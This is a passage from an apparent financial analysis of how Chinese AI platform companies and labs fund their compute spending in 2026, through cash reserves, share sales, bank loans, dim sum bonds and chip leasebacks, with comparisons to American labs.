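The American companies are also better placed to earn the money back. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing power worldwide, and Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses have much higher profit margins than Alibaba's, which rose to 14.5% in the third quarter. The American companies also found it easier to cover the shortfall, by selling bonds.

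But the Chinese deficit has causes that could go away fairly quickly. Tencent's prepayments should shrink if Mitchell is right, and Alibaba's delivery losses are already shrinking. If the prepayments do fall and the losses keep shrinking, the Chinese companies' free cash flow could improve in 2027 without any cut in capex. The American companies probably can't expect the same.

### How long the savings would last

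The Chinese companies had large savings when the boom began, and the obvious reply to Rhodium's warning is that they can spend them. The next table shows, in billions of yuan, how quickly they have been doing so.

| | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba's cash and liquid investments | 573.9 | 474.5 | 487.9 |
| Tencent's cash minus its borrowings | 102.4 | 58.2 | −13.7 |

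The two rows measure different things because only Tencent's figure is net of debt. Tencent (2025) reported total cash of 493.3 billion yuan in September 2025, so even then most of it was matched by borrowing.

Alibaba's savings grew last quarter only because it sold HK$80 billion (about 68 billion yuan) of new shares in August. Without the sale, it would have had roughly 420 billion yuan in September, 154 billion less than a year earlier. The sale also weakens the distinction between platform companies, which supposedly pay from their own cash, and labs, which need shareholders' money. Alibaba still had plenty of savings at the time, so it evidently preferred diluting existing shareholders to drawing down its savings.

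Tencent now owes slightly more than it has in cash. This net debt is small for a company of its size, equal to about two weeks of its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If it grew by 69 billion yuan in each of the five quarters to the end of 2027, it would reach about 360 billion yuan, or a little over one year of those earnings. Lenders would probably accept that, but it would be a big change for a company that told shareholders in its 2025 annual results that its "highly resilient and cash-generative core businesses" (Tencent, 2026) would fund its AI investment. If the prepayments stop, Tencent will need to borrow much less.

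Baidu had 276.6 billion yuan of cash and investments in September, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026), enough to cover outflows at last quarter's rate for more than fourteen years. It plans to announce its first dividend by the end of 2026, if its board agrees. Baidu could afford much more AI capex, and weak profits are a more likely reason for its caution than a shortage of cash. But Alibaba and Tencent can't draw on Baidu's cash and investments, so adding up the three companies' reserves would make the sector look safer than it is.

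Alibaba would save very little by cutting share buybacks, because it has already almost stopped them. Between April and September it spent $383 million (about 2.6 billion yuan) on its own shares, while its free cash outflow was 79.1 billion yuan, so ending buybacks completely would have covered 3% of the outflow. Baidu has spent a similar amount, $373 million, since the start of the year.

Selling stakes in other companies could raise much more. Alibaba's interest and investment income was 73.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, mostly because its shareholdings rose in value. That is more than twice the quarter's free cash outflow, but Alibaba would have to sell the shares to spend the gain. It would get the best price when investors are optimistic, which is also when it can raise money in other ways. In a slump, the stakes would be worth less and buyers would be harder to find.

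Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. That leaves seven more quarters of cash outflow. If Alibaba keeps using up about 40 billion yuan of cash a quarter, as it has since April, it will use 277 billion and have about 210 billion left. If the outflow is 50% larger, it will use 415 billion and have only about 73 billion left, which is uncomfortably little for a company with debts to service.

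Alibaba can probably pay for its current plans without another share sale, but a new price war or a long delay in its AI income could change that. Wu thinks spending on computing power can pay for itself within three years, compared with five for the hypothetical data centre. If he is right, income from servers bought this year will help pay for new ones by 2028. If Alibaba lowered its long-term data centre target, as Wu has said it might, its savings would last longer, and Rhodium's forecast of $193 billion for 2027 would look too high.

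## Whether stock markets and private investors will keep funding the labs

Alibaba sold new shares in August although it had plenty of savings. Independent labs can rarely choose between spending savings and selling shares, because they pay for computing mostly with shareholders' money. Investors provided that money readily for much of 2026, but share prices have fallen a long way since the summer.

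### From 9 billion yuan to 179 billion

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, according to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), about twenty times as much. The 2026 figure also includes money raised by selling shares on the stock exchange, which none of the four could do in 2025.

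Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January and MiniMax a day later. Small investors ordered more than a thousand times as many MiniMax shares as the company had set aside for them, and the price rose 109% on the first day, the financial site 东方财富网 reported. Moonshot stayed private, but its valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August.

DeepSeek took no outside money in its first three years and relied on profits from High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June it raised about 51 billion yuan, more than a quarter of the four labs' total. About 20 billion of that was Liang's own money, so the four labs probably raised closer to 159 billion yuan from other investors.

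Sources differ on why Liang changed course. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, cites a report that Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April convinced Liang that catching up would take far more computing power. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) puts more weight on rivals hiring away DeepSeek's researchers. Staff held share options, but without outside investors nobody knew their value. At the June price, a new staff option pool was worth about 17.5 billion yuan. Both accounts could be true, and if the one about researchers is, a falling valuation can hurt a lab even when it doesn't need to raise money.

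### What a price of 50 times revenue assumes

Young labs have no profits, so investors compare their valuations with their revenue. The table gives Rhodium's ratios of valuation to ARR, as Huxiu reports them, and the growth that would justify them under two assumptions. The first is that investors will pay five times revenue for an AI lab in five years, which is 20 times profit if the lab keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit. The second is that today's investors want to double their money by then, a return of about 15% a year.

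| Lab | Valuation divided by ARR | Revenue growth needed in five years | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 163 | 65 times | 130% |
| Moonshot | 50 | 20 times | 82% |
| Zhipu | 46 | 18 times | 79% |
| OpenAI | 34 | 14 times | 69% |
| Anthropic | 21 | 8 times | 53% |

Moonshot, for example, is valued at 50 times its revenue, and that valuation has to double. If the company is then valued at five times its revenue, its revenue will have to be 20 times what it is today. The labs would need to grow even faster if they sold more shares along the way, because today's investors would own a smaller part of each company.

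On these assumptions, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would together need about $82 billion of revenue a year by 2031, nearly eight times what all seven Chinese developers earn now. Zhipu's revenue grew twentyfold this year, but from only $74 million, and it would now have to grow almost twentyfold again from $1.6 billion.

The ratios are rough. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March, according to a Caixin article reposted by Global Neighbours. Dividing that by the $40 billion of ARR that Rhodium reports gives 21, not 34. The 34 probably comes from dividing the March valuation by an older ARR of about $25 billion.

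DeepSeek's multiple of 163 is also out of date. Liang told investors in September that its ARR had reached $1 billion, more than double the level a few months earlier, according to a report cited in *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek's latest funding round valued it at a reported 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion), about 92 times that ARR.

But annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $1 billion is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's accounts. 动察Beating reported that the company had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan from January to July. That ARR would mean about 560 million yuan a month, more than DeepSeek's revenue for all seven months. Either its sales jumped in August and September, when it also raised its prices, or the two figures measure different things.

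### What a lower valuation costs the owners

Suppose a lab raises $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, which is its value before the new cash arrives. The company is then worth $55 billion, and the new shareholders own 5/55 of it, or 9.1%. Existing owners give up that share, which is called dilution, but they haven't lost any money yet. Someone who owned 20% of $50 billion now owns 18.2% of $55 billion, and both stakes are worth $10 billion.

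If investors value the lab at only $25 billion before they invest, the same $5 billion buys 5/30 of the company, or 16.7%. If the lab is later worth $100 billion, the earlier owners' share will be worth $83 billion instead of $91 billion.

The difference grows with each funding round. After three rounds on the same terms, the original owners keep 75% of the company in the first case and 58% in the second. A low share price therefore makes founders and early investors reluctant to raise money, even though the lab still can. A lab that puts off a share sale has to spend less.

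### Why private investors watch the stock market

Investors in a private lab can't sell their shares on an exchange, so to get their money back they usually need the lab to list or another company to buy it. Suppose an investor expects a lab to list at $100 billion in three years and wants to double their money by then. They can invest at a valuation of $50 billion today. If the shares of similar listed companies halve, the investor may expect the lab to list at only $50 billion, and will then accept a valuation of no more than $25 billion today.

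Huxiu's summary explains Moonshot's high valuation as a bet on what the shares will fetch when the company lists. Investors have few other ways to cash out. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) found that sales of investors' stakes in Chinese AI companies were recovering, but the recovery was selective and mostly domestic.

Some shareholders, such as Tencent and Alibaba, are less concerned with a quick sale. Tencent has invested in all five leading labs that WireScreen (2026) studied, and Alibaba has invested in three. Alibaba is also the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%. Both companies can also benefit from having a lab as a customer or supplier. But both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they may have less money for labs just when other investors lose interest.

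DeepSeek's old source of money, the hedge fund High-Flyer, is also linked to share prices because it trades Chinese shares. The link is probably weaker, because a fund that trades by computer can make money in a falling market.

### The fall in share prices

Logan Wright told CNBC that China's frontier labs would depend heavily on a strong stock market. The market was already falling when Rhodium published its report in September, so the more useful test is whether the labs could keep raising money as it fell further.

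The STAR 50 had fallen about 40% from its July high by 26 October (Mark, 2026, *China's AI-heavy STAR50 index down 40% from July high*). The other common figure, 43%, is consistent with this because it covers late July to 20 November. If the July high is 100, the index was at about 60 on 26 October and at 57 or lower on 20 November, since its late-July level can't have been above that month's high. It therefore lost at least another 5% or so in those four weeks, but most of the fall came earlier. The index would have to rise about 75% from its 20 November level to return to its late-July level.

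Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which trade in Hong Kong and so aren't in the STAR 50, fell much further. The table combines prices from 东方财富网 with the August ARR figures. Zhipu's ratio uses Caixin's June count of 446 million shares, so it is too low if the company has issued more since.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest price in 2026 | HK$2,980, in June | HK$1,330, in March |
| Closing price on 22 October | HK$460.80 | HK$160.70 |
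| Fall from the peak | 85% | 88% |
| Market value divided by ARR | about 16 | about 9 |

On 22 October, MiniMax's shares closed below their IPO price of HK$165. The company's market value was HK$56.8 billion (about $7 billion), down from a peak of more than HK$400 billion, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026).

Zhipu's shares had fallen to HK$329.40 by the morning of 24 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about 12 times its August ARR and nearly three times as much as when it listed in January, but investors who bought at the June peak had lost almost nine-tenths of their money. The next day, Zhipu fell by more than 11% during trading and MiniMax by more than 8%, 东方财富网's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026) reported.

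The labs' shares began falling before the wider slump, so it doesn't fully explain their losses. MiniMax had lost more than half its value by 22 June, before the STAR 50 reached its high. American shares have fallen too. The S&P 500 index of large American companies dropped 11.6% in the 33 trading days after its peak, according to Times of Oman's *US market correction gathers pace, outstrips early dot-com crash decline* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, which holds more technology companies, was down 19.5% from its peak on 25 November. These falls are only a quarter to a half as deep as the STAR 50's.

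The labs' share prices swung sharply partly because few of their shares could be traded, so a little buying or selling moved the price a lot. When a company lists, its early shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months, an arrangement called a lock-up. In June, less than 10% of either lab's shares could change hands, according to an analysis on Huxiu. Zhipu's shares nearly halved in the two weeks to 12 June, then roughly tripled over the next ten days, when it released GLM-5.2 just as Anthropic barred foreign users from its best models.

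MiniMax's early investors became free to sell in stages. The tradable part of its shares was due to rise to 46% in July and 65% in October, and many of the holders were financial investors who could sell at a large profit. At 群核科技, a software company, lock-ups on 93% of the shares ended on a single day, 19 October. The share price more than halved that month, although the company's managers promised the next day not to sell for a year.

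Lock-ups can't fully explain the falls, though. Huxiu expected less than 10% of Zhipu's shares to be tradable even after July, with state-backed investors holding most of the newly released shares and unlikely to sell. Zhipu still fell almost as far as MiniMax. Mark attributes part of the wider Chinese fall to worries about demand for AI, and 东方财富网 links the two labs' losses to their price war. Both explanations concern future revenue, on which a valuation of 46 times ARR mostly depends.

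### What the fall did to planned listings

Zhipu and MiniMax both want a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Huxiu reports that a company registered in the Cayman Islands, as MiniMax is, needs either a market value of 200 billion yuan, or a market value of 20 billion yuan and technology that counts as independently developed and internationally leading. MiniMax's market value fell from about 150 billion yuan in June to about 49 billion on 22 October, which is too low for the first option. It can still qualify under the second if its technology is judged to meet that standard.

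Huxiu described the danger as a loop in which a lower share price makes the Shanghai listing less likely, which lowers the share price further.

Zhipu is a mainland company and can list while making a loss. Caixin reported that it planned to raise 15 billion yuan. At Zhipu's late May value of about HK$880 billion, raising that much would have given new investors about 2% of the company. At the 24 November share price, it would give them about 11%. Existing owners might well accept that, but selling shares now pays for far less computing than it would have in May. Selling an 11% stake then would have raised about 90 billion yuan, six times as much.

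Other companies have kept trying to raise money. Kuaishou's video business, Kling, picked banks in October for a listing that would raise more than $1 billion, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. In the same week, the chipmaker Biren sought about $510 million by selling new shares, and its share price fell 12%. Listed companies could still raise money, though shareholders didn't welcome the sales.

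### DeepSeek's 105.5 billion yuan

DeepSeek's second funding round is the main evidence against Wright's warning. It began in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek raised the target twice while the STAR 50 was falling and ended up with about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), according to press reports collected in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026).

DeepSeek's second funding round has closed, in that the new investors are now on the company register. An investment vehicle that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek joined the register on 17 November, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. The vehicle has 31 new partners, the largest of which are Tencent and CATL, with 9.6% each.

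DeepSeek hasn't confirmed how much it raised, and the register lists only 3.4 billion yuan of contributions to the vehicle, so the register can't show whether all the cash has arrived. But the reported sums fit the register well. New investors who put 105.5 billion yuan into a company worth 615.5 billion afterwards should own 17.1%, very close to the registered stake. Tencent's 9.6% of the 105.5 billion is about 10 billion, the amount the press says it paid.

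Investors were keen enough to accept terms that heavily favoured DeepSeek. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that outside investors in this round get no voting rights. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), some asked for concessions and were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted would-be investors and told them little about itself.

The round is still weaker evidence than its size suggests. Reuters had reported a target valuation of 500 billion yuan in July, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), and the final pre-money valuation was about 510 billion. Investors evidently accepted roughly the July valuation even after the market had dropped by 40%, but DeepSeek sold twice as many shares as it first intended without getting a noticeably better price.

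Many of the buyers also wanted more than a quick profit. 杨 found that they include phone makers, a carmaker, internet companies and two state telecoms operators, and that most of these companies hope to work with DeepSeek. State-backed investors reportedly supplied 27% of the money. If DeepSeek applies to list by the end of this year, second-round investors can sell in 2029 at the earliest and first-round investors in 2031, so this year's share prices matter less to them.

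DeepSeek's new investors will still need buyers for their shares. The company's valuation is about 92 times its ARR, while Zhipu's is about 12 times. At Zhipu's ratio, DeepSeek would be worth $12 billion instead of $92 billion. For the new investors to break even at that ratio, DeepSeek's ARR would have to grow nearly eightfold by the time they sell. That is plausible for a company whose ARR has just doubled in a few months, but it leaves little room for growth to fall short.

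The round diluted existing shareholders, so a 10% stake in DeepSeek became 8.3%. WireScreen put Liang's economic interest at 81.6% in August, which the round would have cut to about 68% if Liang bought no new shares. 动察Beating says Liang still owns more than 75%, but Liang kept control in either case.

DeepSeek's listing is at an early stage. In September the investment bank CITIC Securities was examining the company's books, but the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that starts the listing process in China, 金融界 reported. A person familiar with the matter has since confirmed that CITIC is preparing a STAR Market listing, 郑 reported. DeepSeek hired a finance chief in late September. It reportedly plans to file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, but it has not confirmed this timetable.

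### American labs live on equity too

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its November IPO. American labs also rely on shareholders, so Wright's point about the stock market applies to them in principle.

The OpenAI and Anthropic deals together brought in at least $202 billion. The four Chinese labs have raised about $42 billion this year, counting DeepSeek's second round, or roughly a fifth as much. Their revenue is smaller still by comparison, so they raised about $11 for every dollar of ARR, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $2 in these two deals. The American figure would be higher if it included any other shares the two companies sold this year, but probably not by enough to close the gap. If investors everywhere stopped buying shares, the Chinese labs would have to cut a much larger share of their spending than the American labs would.

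American labs can also wait longer before they list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list this year because of the current state of AI safety, and that it felt no financial pressure to do so. Anthropic had an ARR of at least $65 billion when it listed, nearly 900 times the $74 million that Zhipu had in the month of its own listing.

A company that lists so early gets the money it needs, but its share price then rises and falls while its revenue is still hard to predict. Anthropic sold shares in a month when American technology shares were falling, much as DeepSeek did in China. In both countries, the best-known labs seem able to raise money in a bad market. It is harder to tell whether less famous labs can, since failed funding rounds seldom make the news.

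### How much private money China has

Chinese labs list early partly because they have fewer private investors to turn to. The table compares three measures, in billions of dollars. The first comes from Stanford's AI Index, and Yap quotes the other two.

| Measure | China | United States | American figure divided by Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 12.4 | 285.9 | 23 |
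| Venture funding for AI companies, 2023 to 2026 | barely a tenth of the US figure | more than 380 | about 10 |
| Venture investment, first quarter of 2026 | 20 | 267 | 13 |

Yap runs the Asian arm of a company that lends against shares, so he has an interest in describing other funding as scarce. His figures, however, come from outside sources. The last American figure probably includes OpenAI's funding round. Without that deal, the gap would be about sevenfold instead of thirteenfold.

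Stanford's figure for China, which leaves out government guidance funds, is almost certainly too low. The Chinese research firm Zero2IPO found that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, 185% more than a year earlier, according to OODA Loop (2026). This implies that they raised about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, nearly half of what Stanford counted for the whole year. If the other three quarters had matched it, the total for 2025 would have been about $23 billion, close to twice Stanford's figure.

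Correcting the undercount shrinks the gap by about half, but even $23 billion is only a twelfth of the American total. The Chinese figure is also growing fast. The start-ups in Zero2IPO's count raised more in the first three months of 2026 than Stanford recorded for all of 2025.

The American and Chinese governments both keep some foreign money out of Chinese AI companies. The United States has banned Americans from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In October it issued its first fine under rules of this kind, over a deal involving a Chinese robotics company, Peng noted. In April, China's planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and a lab called StepFun not to accept American money without permission, according to MEXC. The instruction followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese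 roots. That purchase was later undone, and Manus has since raised more than $500 million as an independent company.

DeepSeek turned investors away despite the American ban. Dina goes further, arguing that American pressure is feeding China's funding boom by persuading Chinese companies and investors that they need strong labs of their own. That may be true of the leading labs, but Dina wrote in June, before most of the fall.

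The ban probably matters more for young companies that investors aren't competing to fund. Yap describes early-stage venture capital in China as only just recovering from a three-year drought, while state-guided funds prefer older start-ups. A lab that might have found a backer in California now has to find one in China, where there are fewer investors when Chinese shares fall.

### How long the labs can wait for a better market

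Most effects of the fall may not have appeared yet, because the labs raised so much money before and during it. MiniMax had $1.3 billion of cash at the end of June and raised about $2 billion soon afterwards. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $358 million, 证券时报 reported. At that rate, the money would last more than four years. If losses doubled every year, as MiniMax's adjusted loss roughly did in the year to June, the money would run out in the first half of 2028.

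That means MiniMax can go more than a year without having to sell shares at a low price, but only if it spends no more than it has. Rivals that can still raise money may spend more on their next models.

DeepSeek has much more cash but also bigger plans. Its two rounds raised about 156.5 billion yuan ($23 billion), more than 200 times its net loss from January to July. It now wants its own gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia, 动察Beating reported. VNET's campus in the same region has an estimated cost of about $38 million per megawatt, and at that rate a gigawatt would cost $38 billion. DeepSeek's $23 billion, the most any private Chinese AI lab has ever raised, would cover about three-fifths of that.

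## Whether loans, bonds and leases can take the place of equity

DeepSeek's planned data centre would probably cost about $15 billion more than the company has. Chinese banks lend at low interest rates. Tencent paid a median rate of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans in 2025, according to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report, while five large American technology companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Yet Chinese AI companies sell few bonds, and the labs borrow very little in any form.

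### Cheap money for short-lived chips

Credit is cheap in China partly because banks are short of borrowers. Rhodium Group found that in December 2025 banks made 58% of their loans at or below the benchmark rate of 3%, more than twice the share in 2020 and 2021. New lending has fallen from more than 24 trillion yuan a year in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion. That drop is more than six times the AI capital spending Rhodium forecasts for 2027, so banks have plenty of room to lend to AI companies they trust.

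The gap between 2.8% and 4.4% overstates the Chinese advantage, though, because inflation differs between the two countries. The International Monetary Fund doesn't expect China to emerge from deflation until 2027. If Chinese prices fell by 1% a year and American prices rose by 3%, the yuan loan would cost 3.8% after inflation and the dollar bond only 1.4%.

A low interest rate also helps less with chips than with buildings, because chips age quickly and a careful lender wants the principal back quickly at any rate. In the earlier example, the owner of the hypothetical data centre borrowed 6 billion yuan at 5% and had to pay 1.5 billion in the first year. At 2.8% the payment would be 1.37 billion, only 9% less, because most of it is principal.

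### Two reasons to prefer a bank

The platform companies prefer bank loans to bonds, even though Tencent's and Baidu's long-term yuan bonds pay about 2.6%, slightly less than Tencent's loans. According to Rhodium, as summarised by Huxiu, the companies prefer loans because banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors do and readily accept data centres as collateral.

The first reason applies well to ByteDance, which does not publish its accounts but can show them privately to a few dozen banks. It applies less well to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which already report to shareholders every quarter. The second reason probably matters most to data centre operators, since the largest platform companies can borrow without collateral, as ByteDance did in September.

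The bond market may also be too small for them. Chinese companies that want to avoid American interest rates can sell dim sum bonds, which are yuan bonds issued outside the mainland, mostly in Hong Kong. Total sales reached 1.05 trillion yuan between January and mid-October 2026, according to Yicai's *Chinese Firms Turn to Dim Sum Bonds for Offshore Financing* (2026). That figure covers all borrowers, including governments and banks, and is still less than Rhodium's forecast for Chinese AI capex in 2027. Caixin's *Dim Sum Bonds Shift Toward Main Course From Niche Appetizer* (2026) reports that the market still has trouble absorbing very large deals or very long maturities.

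### Tencent's return to the bond market

China's AI firms had already sold bonds when Rhodium Group wrote in September that they "have not yet turned to bond financing", so the statement was wrong if taken literally. Tencent and Baidu together sold 23.4 billion yuan of dim sum bonds in 2025, a record for Chinese internet companies at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent, Baidu Sell Record Dim Sum Bonds for Cheap Funding* (2025). The food delivery company Meituan followed with 7.1 billion yuan that November.

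Tencent has since borrowed much more. The table's figures for 2025 come from *Chinese Internet Giants Speed Up Issuance of Dim Sum Bonds* (Wang, 2025), those for June from InternetUA's *Tencent залучила $4,6 млрд на тлі нарощування інвестицій у ШІ* (2026), and those for October from AsiaOne's *Tencent raises $7.2b in debt sale as demand defies AI scrutiny* (2026). The amount in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars.

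| Tencent's bond sales | September 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan bonds | 9 billion yuan | 15 billion yuan | 26 billion yuan |
| Dollar bonds | none | $2.45 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Yearly interest on 30-year yuan bonds | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Extra yield on 10-year dollar bonds over US government bonds | none sold | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

Tencent's two bond sales in 2026 raised about 69 billion yuan, almost exactly its free cash outflow in the third quarter. Not all of that was new money for AI. Tencent said it might use some of the June proceeds to refinance old debt, and $1.5 billion of its earlier bonds fell due in January and April, according to The Standard's *Tencent mulling dim sum bond, mainland firms eyeing new issuances*.

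In October investors ordered about four times as many of these bonds as Tencent offered in each currency, even as worries about AI spending were pushing down shares in AI suppliers. But Tencent had to pay 6.1% on its ten-year dollar bond, compared with 2.4% on the ten-year yuan bond, because American rates were high and the extra yield on its dollar bonds had nearly doubled in four months. Goldman Sachs's chief China economist expects the yuan to rise by 2 to 3% a year against the dollar. If it does, the dollar bond will cost Tencent roughly 3 to 4% a year in yuan.

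Rhodium is still right about the scale of bond financing. Caixin reported that Chinese technology, media and telecoms companies sold 31 billion yuan of dim sum bonds in 2025. That was 7% of the AI capex implied by Rhodium's figures for that year. Tencent's two bond sales in 2026 were also about 7% of the AI capex forecast for this year. Even Tencent borrowed mainly from banks. At the end of March it had 259 billion yuan of bank loans and 127.8 billion yuan of unsecured debt such as bonds, according to S&P figures quoted by Oswald Chan (2026) in *HKEX*.

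Tencent's finances have also worsened since lenders assessed them in June. S&P then expected its free cash flow to stay close to 200 billion yuan a year, but by Tencent's own measure it was about minus 26 billion yuan for the first nine months. Tencent can probably still borrow cheaply, though lenders may charge more if the prepayments that caused the outflow don't shrink.

### ByteDance's $29.6 billion

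ByteDance is borrowing more than six times as much in a single loan as the sector raised from dim sum bonds in 2025. The loan is syndicated, meaning that many banks each lend part of the total on the same terms. ByteDance first asked for $20 billion, but raised the amount to $29.6 billion after nearly 30 banks offered more than $30 billion. It was still finalising the deal on 7 September, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026).

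The loan runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it by two. The opening interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars, The Next Web reported. ByteDance paid 0.85 points above SOFR on its $10.8 billion loan in 2024. If SOFR averaged 4%, the new loan would cost about $1.4 billion a year in interest. The smaller margin would save only about $50 million a year, but it shows that banks were willing to lend ByteDance nearly three times as much on better terms.

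ByteDance pledged no property or shares for its $29.6 billion loan, according to Outlook Business' *ByteDance Secures $29.6 Bn Loan From Nearly 30 Banks for AI Expansion*, so the banks are relying on its income from TikTok, Douyin and its other businesses. Chinese banks provided more than 60% of the loan, although the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated it.

ByteDance told the banks the loan was for general corporate purposes, and one person involved said it would pay for projects outside China. ByteDance has agreed to use computing power from several data centres under construction in Southeast Asia, but November's American rule on advanced chips in overseas data centres may make the money harder to spend as planned. Even if it is spent abroad, the loan could indirectly help ByteDance's Chinese data centres by leaving more of the company's own cash for them.

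The loan would cover 42% of one year's capex at ByteDance's highest reported budget of $70 billion. It falls due in 2029, or in 2031 with the extension, when many of the chips bought this year will be nearing the end of their useful lives. ByteDance must therefore repay it with income from chips that have already recouped their cost, with advertising revenue or by borrowing again.

Alibaba could surely have borrowed the HK$80 billion it raised by selling shares in August. It earmarked all the proceeds for AI infrastructure, days after reporting a 75% fall in profit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba is raising $10.2bn and spending all of it on AI*). At Tencent's loan rate, the interest would have been only about 1.9 billion yuan a year. Alibaba probably wanted money it would never have to repay, since it expects to keep spending more than it earns until 2028. An article on 钛媒体 suggests that the large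 companies are all raising money early, while investors are still willing to provide it.

### What the labs would owe

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan from shareholders in the first eight months of 2026. If they had instead borrowed it for five years at 5%, they would owe about 45 billion yuan ($6.7 billion) in the first year, while their combined ARR is about $4 billion. Even at Tencent's 2.8% rate, they would owe $6.1 billion. Lower interest rates can't close this gap, because the labs don't earn enough to repay the principal alone.

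AI labs also have little to pledge as collateral. Much of a lab's value lies in its researchers, who can leave, and in models that a rival may surpass within months.

Some Chinese banks are trying to lend to such companies anyway. Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and others now offer "token loans" based on a company's computing power and token use instead of its property. Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch Token Loans to Fund AI Firms* (2026) reports that they typically lend several million yuan per borrower. MiniMax lost about 13 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, so a 5 million yuan loan would have covered its losses for about nine hours. These loans are probably more useful to small companies that build products on other people's models.

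Labs benefit indirectly from debt. A cloud company can borrow to buy servers and rent them to a lab, which then only has to pay the rent. But since much of the rent comes from the lab's shareholders, this only spreads the cost of the lab's computing over several years. If the shareholders stop funding the lab, the cloud company must still repay its loan.

### Leasing chips, and selling them to rent them back

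Companies without a platform company's income can also lease their chips. In a finance lease, a leasing firm buys equipment that the customer has chosen, and the customer pays for it in instalments, much as they would repay a loan. The leasing firm owns the equipment until the customer has paid in full, so it doesn't have to go to court to establish a claim on the equipment if the customer goes bankrupt.

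In the hypothetical data centre, a leasing firm could buy the 6 billion yuan of chips and servers, so the owner would have to fund only the site and the building, at 4 billion. If the lease ran for four years at 5%, the owner would pay 1.69 billion yuan a year, and the data centre's yearly cash of 2 billion would just cover this. After two payments the owner would still owe 3.15 billion. If the owner then went bankrupt and the used equipment sold for 30% of its original price, the leasing firm would get 1.8 billion and lose 1.35 billion.

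In a sale-and-leaseback, a company sells equipment it already owns to a leasing firm for cash and rents it back, so the equipment stays where it is. This is a sensible way to raise money once, but the company can also spend the cash on more chips and do the same with those. The table shows the result, in billions of yuan, for a company that starts with 1 billion of its own and receives 80% of the purchase price from leasing firms each time.

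| Number of leasebacks | Chips in use | Owed to leasing firms | Fall in chip prices that wipes out the company's own money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| One | 1.80 | 0.80 | 56% |
| Two | 2.44 | 1.44 | 41% |
| Three | 2.95 | 1.95 | 34% |

The bankrupt company in Sichuan bought AI chips in this way, and 15 leasing firms lost money on it. Each firm may have thought itself safe because it had paid less for each batch of chips than the batch had cost.

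Regulators were already discouraging leasebacks, although not because of AI chips. In an October 2023 notice, they told leasing firms to do fewer of them and to aim for at least half of new leasing business in 2026 to be direct leases, in which the firm buys new equipment for a customer, according to China Securities Journal (2025). The newspaper also found that cheap bank loans were reducing leasing firms' profits. That probably gives the firms a reason to look for customers whom banks turn away.

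In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in China involved finance leases, according to figures from a government research institute quoted by Huxiu. The share of the money that came from leases must be lower, because a project counts even if it leases only some of its servers. Still, more than half of new projects are exposed to the price of used equipment or rely on firms that are exposed to it.

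Old chips may hold their value better than lenders fear. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in August that Nvidia chips it bought in 2018 and 2020 were still running at close to full load, 钛媒体 reported. The 2018 chips have lasted about eight years, compared with the four or six assumed in the hypothetical example. But Wu was defending heavy spending to investors, and old chips stay in use partly because American export controls make new ones scarce. If Chinese factories ended that shortage, the leasing firms' collateral would lose value quickly.

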